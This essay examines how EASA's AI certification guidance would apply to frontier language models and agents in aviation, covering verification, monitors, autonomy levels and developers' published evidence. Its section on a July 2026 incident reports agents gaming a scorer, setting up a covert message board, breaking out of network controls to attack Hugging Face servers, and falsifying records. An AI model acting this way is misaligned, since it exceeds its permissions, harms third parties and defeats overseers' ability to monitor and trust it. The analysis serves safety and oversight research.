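Other maintenance projects rely on hosted services. Lufthansa Technik announced more than 50 AI use cases based on Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 20 October 2026, Boeing introduced Dataliner, a maintenance platform built with Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry (Comoglio, 2026, *Boeing Launches Dataliner AI Fleet Data Platform with Microsoft*). The difficulties with hosted models would matter for these systems wherever staff acted on an output without checking it.

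Airbus may go further. It signed an agreement with the French developer Mistral AI in May 2026, and Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance* (2026) identifies documentation and pilot assistance as the first applications. The company's statement, reproduced in AI Spectrum India's *Airbus partners with Mistral AI to strengthen use of AI*, describes a scope from initial design to "on-board capabilities", and Airbus expects tailored support from Mistral's experts. Newswav's *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France’s Mistral* notes Mistral's focus on open-weight models, which would let Airbus freeze a version and test it on its own computers. A close partner might also obtain training records that an ordinary customer could not.

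The two applications differ greatly in how easily people can check the results. An engineer can review a draft manual for days before releasing it, while a pilot may have seconds to judge a suggestion. Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in a competition at EASA's AI Days in September 2026, has developed FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information and compare options. Ryan reports that the company wants the crew to be able to trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. Keeping the pilot in that role helps only if the pilot has time to follow the reasoning and enough other information to spot a mistake.

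It is still unclear how critical a function EASA will allow an off-the-shelf language model to support, because mefby gives no level for the limits in Proposed Issue 03. A cautious applicant might plan for level D at most, as for unsupervised learning.

BMW's agreement with Mistral, announced on the same day as Airbus's, covers a task whose results can be better checked by independent means. BMW runs thousands of virtual crash tests a week and plans to train AI systems on its archive of simulations. EASA calls a fast model that imitates a slower simulation a "surrogate". It distinguishes surrogates that only help engineers search for a good design from those whose results replace the simulation. When a surrogate only helps with the search, a full simulation or a physical crash test can expose a dangerous mistake before the car goes on sale. A surrogate that replaces the simulation must be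 about as credible as the simulation, or the applicant must compensate for the difference.

### When checking the output is enough

EASA accepts that a tool may need no qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". This principle could solve much of the problem of missing supplier evidence, because the applicant does not need to know how the supplier trained the model if the check is good enough.

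Full verification is hard, even for a troubleshooting assistant. If the assistant suggests that a faulty sensor caused a warning, a mechanic can test the sensor using the approved manual, and the result does not depend on the model. But if the assistant reports no other likely causes, the mechanic can verify this only by repeating the search that the assistant was meant to make unnecessary. Checks like these catch wrong suggestions more easily than omissions. EASA also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and someone who has seen 500 good suggestions may check the next one less carefully.

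Certification assistants have the same weakness. *AI-aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (Stoppa, 2025) proposes using language models to help engineers work through large sets of regulations. An engineer can look up each rule the system cites, but needs a separate search to find a relevant rule it missed.

A tool needs qualification when nobody verifies its output. The existing standard, ED-215 (DO-330 in the United States), has five qualification levels. The strictest is for tools that could put an error into level A software, and the least strict typically covers tools that could only fail to detect an error. At the least strict level, users can rely mainly on their own tests of the tool against its operational requirements. Higher levels require evidence of how the supplier developed the tool, so a closed language model is unlikely to reach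 them.

The rules for AI tools are unfinished. In Issue 02, EASA planned to link machine learning to ED-215 in domains without software assurance guidance. Slides from a 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, list a draft international standard, ISO 22440, which has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

### When a monitor is as hard to build as the function

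A person may not have time to verify the model's output in flight, so the applicant can put a conventional monitor between the model and the rest of the aircraft. The monitor accepts the output or switches to a simpler backup. Engineers develop the monitor and the backup to the assurance level that the failure condition requires, so the safety case can rely much less on the model.

This works well when a proposal is hard to find but easy to check. A model might suggest a diversion airport based on the weather, the passengers' needs and a technical fault. A conventional program can then verify that the runway is long enough and that the aircraft has the fuel to get there. The program only has to show that the airport is safe, not that it is the best choice.

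Monitoring the frequency reader is harder. If the reader handles 20 messages an hour and gets one in 10,000 wrong, it makes 0.002 errors an hour. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁵ per hour for a major failure condition, the monitor can miss no more than one error in 200. Checking against a list of published frequencies catches impossible suggestions, but probably not 199 out of 200 errors, because many wrong answers will be real frequencies for another sector. To catch those, the monitor has to determine which frequency the controller gave, which would make it a second frequency reader.

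If that second reader is also a neural network, testing it separately brings little benefit. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one error in 200 requires testing it on about 600 of the first reader's errors and having it catch them all. If the first reader makes one error in 10,000 messages, collecting 600 errors takes six million messages, as many as testing the whole system directly. Engineers could create artificial errors instead, but these might be easier to catch than real ones. A conventional monitor avoids this problem because engineers can verify it against its requirements without waiting for the model to fail.

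Sometimes the independent check already exists outside the aircraft. For example, pilots read a new frequency back to the controller, who knows what the instruction was and can correct a mistake. Controllers do not share the model's training data or its systematic errors, but the applicant would still need evidence of how often they notice a wrong read-back.

No comparable check exists for free conversation with a virtual co-pilot, because a monitor would have to take into account the situation and what the pilot already knows. According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 includes an independent "operational oversight system" that emulates a watchful human in highly automated operations. That system might be a set of conventional limits on position, speed and fuel for a narrow operation, but to oversee a general assistant it would need much the same abilities as the assistant, and its developer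 would have to produce much the same evidence.

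## Levels of authority and levels of assurance for agentic systems

How much oversight a system needs depends partly on what it may do without human approval. EASA grades this with AI levels, which run from 0 to 3B according to who makes the decisions and who can override them. Assurance levels reflect how severe a failure would be. The two scales are largely independent, and EASA notes that even a Level 1A system, which only provides information, could be safety-critical. For example, a wrong reading on an altitude display can cause a crash that kills everyone on board.

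The AI level and the assurance level both affect which objectives an applicant must meet. Some objectives apply only at or above a certain AI level. A higher assurance level makes more objectives compulsory and requires independent checking for some of them.

### The boundaries between AI levels

EASA based its scale on a model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. They divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions and carrying out actions.

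| AI level | What the system does | Human authority | What separates it from the level before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Not applicable | Lowest level |
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for a user | Full | A user interacts with it directly |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between options | Full | It supports a decision |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | It carries out actions, and the user can check every decision and intervene in every action |
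| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and acts on them | Partial | It takes over some authority, shares the user's picture of the situation and can reallocate tasks in real time |
| 3A | Makes decisions and acts on them | Limited | A person can override it only where safety or security requires, after an alert |
| 3B | Makes decisions and acts on them | None | Nobody is involved in the operation |

Issue 02 begins at Level 1A, and EASA describes Level 0 in its conference paper. At the end of an approach, a Level 1B system might advise the pilot whether to land or go around. A Level 2A system would continue the landing by itself, but the pilot could still decide to go around. In EASA's example of Level 3A, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

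Under CL-01, the applicant classifies the whole system by its high-level tasks. If several levels apply, the applicant assigns the highest one that the system's full capability reaches. That level is static, unlike the levels in ordinary automation schemes, which can change with the phase of flight. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

EASA's boundary between Level 1 and Level 2A is unclear for some agents. A system is Level 2A if it automatically carries out a course of action, even when the user made the decision. But according to a note in the same guidance, Level 1 systems can also act automatically, and this is irrelevant to the classification. A coding agent that proposes a command and runs it after the user approves could fit either description, though the rule about doubtful cases points to Level 2A.

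### Four uses of the same model

| Use | Who decides | What a person can realistically check | Likely AI level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant without tools | The user | Each answer | 1A or 1B |
| Coding agent that asks before acting | The user | Each proposed action | 2A |
| Agent that works unattended for a day | The agent | Alerts and the final result | 3A, or 3B if nobody responds to alerts |
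| Large team of agents | The agents, including some that direct others | Alerts and a small sample of the work | 3A at best |

The first row has a precedent. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) presents a language-model tool that suggests combinations of hazards to safety analysts, and classes it as Level 1A. Experts review every output before it enters any document used for certification. This review leaves the decisions to people, as Level 1 requires, but it does not determine whether the tool is 1A or 1B. If the tool also recommended which hazards to accept, it would probably be Level 1B, however thorough the review.

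A single coding product can operate at most of these levels within an hour. A programmer might ask what a function does (1A), ask which of two fixes is better (1B), and approve an edit that the agent then makes (2A). They might then let the agent choose and test its own fixes while they watch (2B), and later leave it to work unattended and notify them if something goes wrong (3A). Under EASA's rule, the whole product is Level 3A, which Issue 02 does not cover.

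Parasuraman's model would describe that hour better, because it grades each of the four functions separately. EASA has a practical reason for using one fixed level, since the level helps determine what the developer must do before anyone uses the system. An applicant could solve the problem by removing the unattended mode and having a conventional program hold every command until the user approves it. Engineers could verify that program with the ordinary V-shaped process.

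### When nobody can follow the work

An unattended agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 2,880 actions in eight hours. A person who needs 30 seconds to check each action would need 24 hours to check them all. The supplier could still truthfully claim that the user can override the agent at any time, because the stop button works throughout.

The agent still would not qualify for Level 2B. EASA defines supervision at that level as being able to actively monitor the system's tasks and intervene in every action, while the person and the system share an understanding of the situation. A user who is hours behind can stop the agent but has no basis for deciding when. In its conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For agents, an applicant could start to answer by comparing how fast the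 system acts with how fast a person can check its actions.

If only important actions needed approval, say one in 100, the user would have a manageable number to check, about 29 a day. A conventional rule could select these actions, for instance by holding any command that changes a file outside the project folder. If the model selects them instead, the user sees only the actions it flags, which is much closer to the alerts of Level 3A.

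EASA added Level 3 in Proposed Issue 03, for operations in which the user is remote or absent. According to mefby, the draft has two forms of oversight for this level. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system alerts them. In delegated oversight, the independent oversight system described earlier replaces the person monitoring the system. Both are meant to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight, though it is debatable whether a machine can provide it.

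Remote oversight works only if the right event triggers an alert and the person who receives it understands what it means. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had alerts, but its staff did not recognise how serious the situation was.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit vulnerabilities in software. It had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store they shared.

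Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed most of what followed. They work for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and OpenAI gave them access to the agents' messages and reasoning. Many agents had unintentionally impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board inside Artifactory, where agents left messages as directory names.

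About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. One agent acted as a coordinator and made roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work traceable to the coordinator. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

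The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's incident report. People had several earlier chances to intervene:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run.
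- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made Artifactory unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI took Artifactory offline and blocked the routes it knew about, then resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI was not aware of it at the time (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026) and detected suspicious activity only on 19 July.

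This was a laboratory test with no end user in EASA's sense, so the AI levels apply only by analogy. The intended arrangement was closest to Level 3A, because each agent worked alone in its sandbox and staff could stop a run after an alert. During the attack, the agents were in effect at Level 3B, because nobody who could stop them was aware of their actions.

That is a difference of one level, but the possible consequences had grown from a spoiled test to a break-in at another company. The AI level measures how freely a system decides, not how far its actions can reach. EASA deals with reach mainly through the operational domain, and it expects a system to detect when it has left that domain. In this case network controls formed the boundary, and the agents got around them through flaws in Artifactory, which is conventional software. Software that confines an agent therefore needs an assurance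 level that matches the harm the agent could do outside the boundary.

The incident also shows that an override offers little protection at this scale. The agents sent a message or file about every six or seven seconds, day and night, for five days. Even afterwards, Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified records, though only on a small scale. Remote oversight therefore requires a record that the agents cannot edit.

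Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the company says the guardrails on its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how often released agents misbehave, but it is better evidence about oversight, because trained staff misjudged the alerts the tools raised.

### The assurance levels EASA accepts

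For supervised learning in airborne systems, EASA initially accepts levels C and D and excludes A and B. Its limit for air traffic management is slightly lower, because it also excludes software levels that it treats as comparable to level C. EASA limits unsupervised learning to level D. If an assessor treats pretraining as unsupervised, a frontier model can support only functions whose failure would have minor effects, unless the wider system's design justifies a lower level than usual.

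It is uncertain whether the wider system can do this, because EASA bars any reduction in assurance level for items inside an AI/ML constituent. On a strict reading, this removes the usual credit for an independent monitor, so if the function needs level B, the model does too, which EASA does not accept. On a looser reading, the system's architecture first sets the level of the whole constituent, and the bar applies only to further reductions inside it. EASA allows different constituents to have different levels, which fits the looser reading, but an applicant whose safety case depends on a monitor should settle the question with EASA first.

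Level D also makes the W easier to complete. At that level, EASA seems to leave several of the hardest objectives to the applicant's discretion, including generalisation bounds (LM-04) and the stability of the learning algorithm (LM-11). A frontier developer could then skip the repeated training runs it can least afford, but only for uses where failure matters little.

### Whether a dangerous model needs an unavailable level

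A sceptic could argue from these limits that no frontier model can enter an aviation system yet:

1. The assurance level depends on the severity of the worst failure.
2. A frontier model can cause severe harm.
3. Severe harm calls for level A or B.
4. EASA does not accept machine learning at level A or B.
5. EASA therefore cannot accept a frontier model in any system.

The first premise is sound, and so is the fourth for now, although EASA plans to revisit its limits as it gains experience. The argument goes wrong between the first two premises, because severity belongs to a function within a particular system, while the second premise is about what the model could do elsewhere. A frequency reader that can output only a published channel or "none" cannot attack a server, even if the model inside it could do so in another system.

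The argument is much stronger for an agent with network access and broad permissions. If such an agent could alter the maintenance records of a whole fleet, the worst failure might well be hazardous or catastrophic, and the applicant would need an assurance level that is not available.

Harm outside aviation complicates the third premise. The severity classes cover danger to an aircraft and the people on board, so they don't clearly cover the theft of a code repository. But EASA wants the risk that AI introduces to people, property and critical infrastructure to be no higher than that of an equivalent traditional system. An assessor could use this to justify counting wider harms, but would still have to decide how to grade their severity.

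The practical way to keep agents within the accepted levels is to limit what they can reach. This shifts much of the burden of proof to conventional controls, and the July incident is a warning that those controls must work well.

### Misuse and deliberate action as failures

Harm from a frontier model does not always fit aviation's usual pattern, in which a mistake in development causes a part to fail.

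If a user tricks a model into explaining how to disable a safety system, the model may be working as designed. EASA handles deliberate misuse mainly as a security matter. Under IS-01 to IS-03, the applicant identifies security risks that affect safety, documents how it will reduce them, and verifies that the controls work. A pilot's misunderstanding of the system is a human factors problem, and EASA has separate guidance on managing such errors.

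An agent that breaks its instructions to pass a test is harder to classify, because no outsider has attacked it and all its parts still run. It is most useful to treat this as a failure caused by errors in the learning process, such as rewards that encourage cheating. EASA's means of compliance for SA-01 already call for a list of the ways an AI/ML constituent can fail, and for ways to detect each one. The applicant could add "acts outside its permissions" to that list without deciding whether a model can intend anything.

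Estimating the probability of this failure is the difficult part. Suppose that each agent has a 0.5% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds one is

1 − 0.995¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way past a barrier can share it with the others. Adding barriers also helps less against agents than against random faults, because agents keep looking for the weakest point and learn from each failed attempt.

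Security engineers already plan for opponents who search for weaknesses. An applicant should therefore treat unauthorised action as a failure mode in the safety assessment and as a threat from inside the system in the security assessment. OpenAI's related conclusion from the incident was that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks must be robust and independent of one another.

### Credit for safety benefits and service experience

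According to mefby, Proposed Issue 03 would let an applicant reduce the required assurance level by one if the AI demonstrably makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case. The reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failure conditions, and no system's assurance level could fall below a set minimum.

EASA mentions no such credit in its announcement of the draft or in its conference paper. In the paper, EASA accepts that some AI applications have a demonstrable safety benefit, but insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. The credit would also be a change from Issue 02, which bars reductions inside an AI/ML constituent. Applicants should therefore treat it as a proposal that could still change.

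If EASA adopts the credit, it could lower some level B functions to level C, where EASA accepts supervised learning. A model that counts as unsupervised has to get down to level D, so it would benefit only if its function needed level C. Even that would depend on the floor, which mefby does not specify.

The draft also gives some weight to service experience, including data from "shadow operations", the background running described earlier. A fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would log 1.5 million hours annually. If no failures occurred, the operator could claim a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour with 95% confidence after about ten weeks, but a claim of 10⁻⁷ would take 20 years. Service experience could therefore help with major failure conditions but hardly with hazardous ones, and the count might have to restart whenever the supplier replaced the model.

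Shadow operation is less useful for an agent than for the frequency reader. An agent's actions change what it sees next, so its shadow record is informative only until it would have acted differently from the crew. If the agent and crew differ at 1% of steps, half of the runs will have diverged within 69 steps. After a run diverges, engineers can only simulate what the agent would have done or give it real authority and observe what it does.

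## What frontier developers' published evidence would satisfy

Shadow operation gives an applicant outcome evidence, which shows how well a finished system behaves. Process evidence shows that people built the system properly, for instance by validating its requirements, controlling its data and having someone else check the results. Collins Aerospace gave the FAA both kinds for its network that recommends cruising altitudes. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the company's white paper covered the network's design and ODD, its data collection and training procedure, and its test results. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance for the function at level D.

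Outcome evidence is more direct, but it reveals little about rare failures. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a system contains a serious fault. If the fault would cause a failure about once in 1,000 hours, 3,000 hours of testing without a failure reduce that chance to about 0.05%. If the fault would cause a failure only once in a million hours, the same test leaves the chance at almost exactly 1%. Only better work before the test can reduce the chance of such a fault, which is why aviation relies on process evidence for rare failures.

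However, process evidence is only as good as the process, and nobody has yet measured how many errors in learned behaviour the W-shaped process catches.

### Two published records

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, checkpoints and training logs for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical record of a leading closed model. The two products have the same weights, but Fable has stricter safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

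Neither developer set out to meet EASA's objectives, so the verdicts below are judgements. "Not published" means the evidence is not public, though the developer may hold it internally. "Not meaningful" means the objective depends on a defined use, which a general model lacks.

| Objectives | Olmo 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and ODD (DA-02 to DA-07) | Not meaningful: the report names broad skills, such as coding | Not meaningful: the usage policy lists prohibited uses |
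| Data traceability and version control (CM-01, part of DM-07) | Met: source data, final mixes and processing code | Not published: the card names only types of source and cleaning methods |
| Labels and preparation (DM-02 to DM-05) | Partly met: post-training data and code | Not published: the card gives only a brief description |
| Independent data sets (DM-06) | Partly met: a tool for finding test items in training data | Not published for the corpus; the card has a blocklist for one test |
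| Completeness and representativeness (part of DM-07) | Not meaningful: the data have no ODD to match | Not meaningful, for the same reason |
| Design and training environment (LM-01 to LM-03) | Partly met: architecture and training code | Not published: the card describes training in outline |
| Generalisation bounds (LM-04, LM-14) | Not met: the report gives benchmark scores instead | Not published: the card gives test results instead |
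| Training records (LM-05) | Met: logs and intermediate checkpoints | Partly met: the card's training data review |
| Bias, variance and repeatability (LM-07, LM-08, LM-11) | Partly met: the report describes repeated post-training runs | Not published: the card covers the finished model |
| Performance and robustness (LM-09, LM-10, LM-12, LM-13) | Partly met: benchmark results and test code | Partly met: the card's tests of ability, safety and resistance to attack |
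| Running model (IMP-01 to IMP-11) | Not meaningful: the release has no target system | Partly met: the card's tests on claude.ai and internal monitoring |
| Verification of verification (DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12) | Not meaningful: there is no ODD to cover | Partly met: the card's sections on blind spots and reliability |

Olmo 3 does best on data traceability, where corpus size seems to pose the greatest difficulty. The team published 9 trillion tokens of source text for pretraining and the mix it used. That source text had already been cleaned, so an applicant would have to explain the earlier steps or declare the cleaned text as the origin. People can also trace the model's written reasoning to matching passages in the training data. This would help find the root cause of an anomaly, one purpose of traceability that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, but a match does not prove that the passage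 caused the answer.

Repeatability is more feasible to demonstrate than its entry suggests. Training the original 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. The 29 runs needed to show that fewer than one in ten would fail would therefore cost about $80 million, which is a lot for an avionics supplier but not for a large manufacturer or a government. Post-training took nine of the 56 days, or about $440,000 at the same rate. The team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings rather than to measure variance, but another laboratory could use the published code to measure it.

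The Anthropic card has more process evidence than one might expect. Anthropic reviewed its training data for reward hacking and lying in reinforcement learning environments, and for signs that the model was reasoning about its grader. The card also has a section on possible blind spots in the company's automated behavioural audit. Without an ODD, Anthropic cannot show that its tests are complete, but looking for weaknesses in its own checks serves some of the same purpose as verification of verification. The company also had Claude review the alignment assessment, though EASA would be unlikely to count that review as independent.

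Anthropic's card also identifies the version tested in each section, and the results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise specified. On claude.ai, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An assessor needs this kind of result to separate the model's behavior from the effects of the product around it.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is even briefer about data, with one sentence on diverse datasets and filtering, but its fixed jailbreak tests are better designed than that suggests. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so those prompts have a separate source from the training data, which many public benchmarks lack. OpenAI also ran these tests without its production safeguards, so filters could not hide a weakness in the model.

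Even good outcome evidence leaves a gap. In OpenAI's tests of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, the rate at which the model resisted them rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent and as strong as those in the test, an attacker would still have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 tries.

The open record is therefore strongest on process and the closed records on outcomes, but an applicant needs both for the same model. The closed evidence also becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that Fable 5.1's successor arrived on 9 November, 69 days after the Fable 5.1 card. By contrast, an applicant can keep a downloaded copy of Olmo 3 for as long as the aircraft flies.

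### Thresholds, safety cases and the Code of Practice

The best known of frontier developers' other approaches to assurance is the safety framework with capability thresholds. The developer defines a dangerous level of ability, tests whether a model has reached it, and strengthens its safeguards if so. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The next threshold is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, and Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had not reached it.

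OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works similarly. GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, monitored all its tool use and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. OpenAI also paused internal work that did not comply.

Thresholds resemble assurance levels in that greater potential harm calls for stricter measures. But an aviation safety assessment starts from the failure of a particular function, while a capability threshold concerns what the model could do in any setting. Misreading one radio frequency in ten would not make a language model cross any threshold. The frameworks can replace some of the adversarial testing under LM-13, but not the data objectives or the tests of ordinary performance. The developer also sets the thresholds and decides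 whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house, although it also uses outside testers. The evaluation organisation METR reached findings consistent with Anthropic's assessment of the model's ability to automate AI research.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Its author breaks a main claim into smaller ones until each has evidence that a reviewer can examine. For the radio frequency reader, the main claim might be that wrong suggestions cause a major failure condition no more than once in 100,000 hours. It could rest on three smaller claims:

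- The reader gets at most one message in 10,000 wrong.
- Pilots miss at most one wrong suggestion in 100.
- Controllers catch at least half of the errors that pilots miss when they read back the frequency.

At 20 messages an hour, these figures give 20 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 0.5 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. Testing the first claim takes about 30,000 messages without an error, compared with six million to test the whole claim directly. This reduction depends on the three kinds of mistake being independent. A reviewer should challenge that assumption, because a noisy radio channel could mislead the reader, the pilot and the controller at once.

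A developer might argue that a frontier model is too weak to cause a disaster, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Part of Anthropic's card updates the "claims and core argument" behind its view of alignment risk, in a form close to a safety case. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from very low to low after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It was sensible to revise the estimate in response to outcomes, but the revision also shows that the company had been too confident in its earlier argument.

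A safety case can include all the evidence from a W-shaped process, but it can also omit any objective that the argument does not seem to need, so a lot depends on the reviewer. Small doubts also add up. If a case needs five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 77%.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, providers of the most capable models assess risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, decide whether those risks are acceptable, and report on their models to the EU's AI Office.

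*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department, examines the Code's rules on who does this work. Commitment 8 requires a provider to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must also ensure that the people responsible have enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements correspond to EASA's provisions for organisations but hardly at all to the W's technical objectives, so a company could assign every responsibility correctly without knowing whether its training data contained a backdoor.

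| Approach | What it could replace in the W | Control of training data | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Some adversarial testing (LM-13) | Not generally required | Some outside testing, but the developer makes the decision |
| Safety case | Any objective that the argument can do without | Only if a claim depends on it | Only if the regulator or reviewer insists |
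| Code of Practice | Some adversarial testing (LM-13) | Records of origin and curation, but no test of completeness | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

None of the three requires the developer to show that the data suit a defined use. This makes them easier to apply to general models, but an aviation applicant would still have to produce that evidence for its own system.

### Who would carry safety engineering over

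DG CNECT favors carrying some of the discipline over to general models. It compares Commitment 8 with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the result into priorities and a checklist for providers. It carries over management practices, which do not need an ODD. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also borrows from safety engineering with its "defense in depth across the model lifecycle". Its lifecycle starts with containing models during research and continues through internal and external deployment. The W-shaped process starts with requirements, so the two are more alike in their vocabulary than in the order of their work.

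EASA most clearly represents the view that certification requires a defined system and use, since it reportedly holds that artificial general intelligence cannot currently be certified. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) raises a narrower technical objection, that the current W applies only to supervised learning. It also acknowledges criticism of both the W and its own proposed extension. A better process might overcome the supervised-learning objection, but it would not provide an intended function for a system that lacks one.

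The FAA would apply the discipline to deployed systems, one project at a time. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it prefers existing certification methods unless they are clearly insufficient, and wants to start with narrow, low-criticality functions. It also warns against personifying AI, because responsibility must stay with designers and developers. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer want the American and European approaches either to converge or to coexist in a practical way.

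For aircraft, the FAA's position is the most convincing of the three, because a deployed function has a failure condition that engineers can classify. It is less convincing as a general rule for frontier development, because a rule that began at deployment would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which were part of an internal evaluation. OpenAI's later decision to require alignment tests before internal use addresses that problem better and does not depend on knowing how customers will use the model.

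Nobody appears to have published an attempt to take a language model through all the learning assurance objectives. Stoppa comes closest, with a concept for making a certification assistant's data and model transparent enough to meet EASA's demands for trustworthiness, but this covers only part of the W-shaped process. Olmo 3 would be a good candidate for a complete trial on one narrow task, such as reading radio frequencies, because an assessor could inspect the pretraining data and repeat at least the later stages of training.
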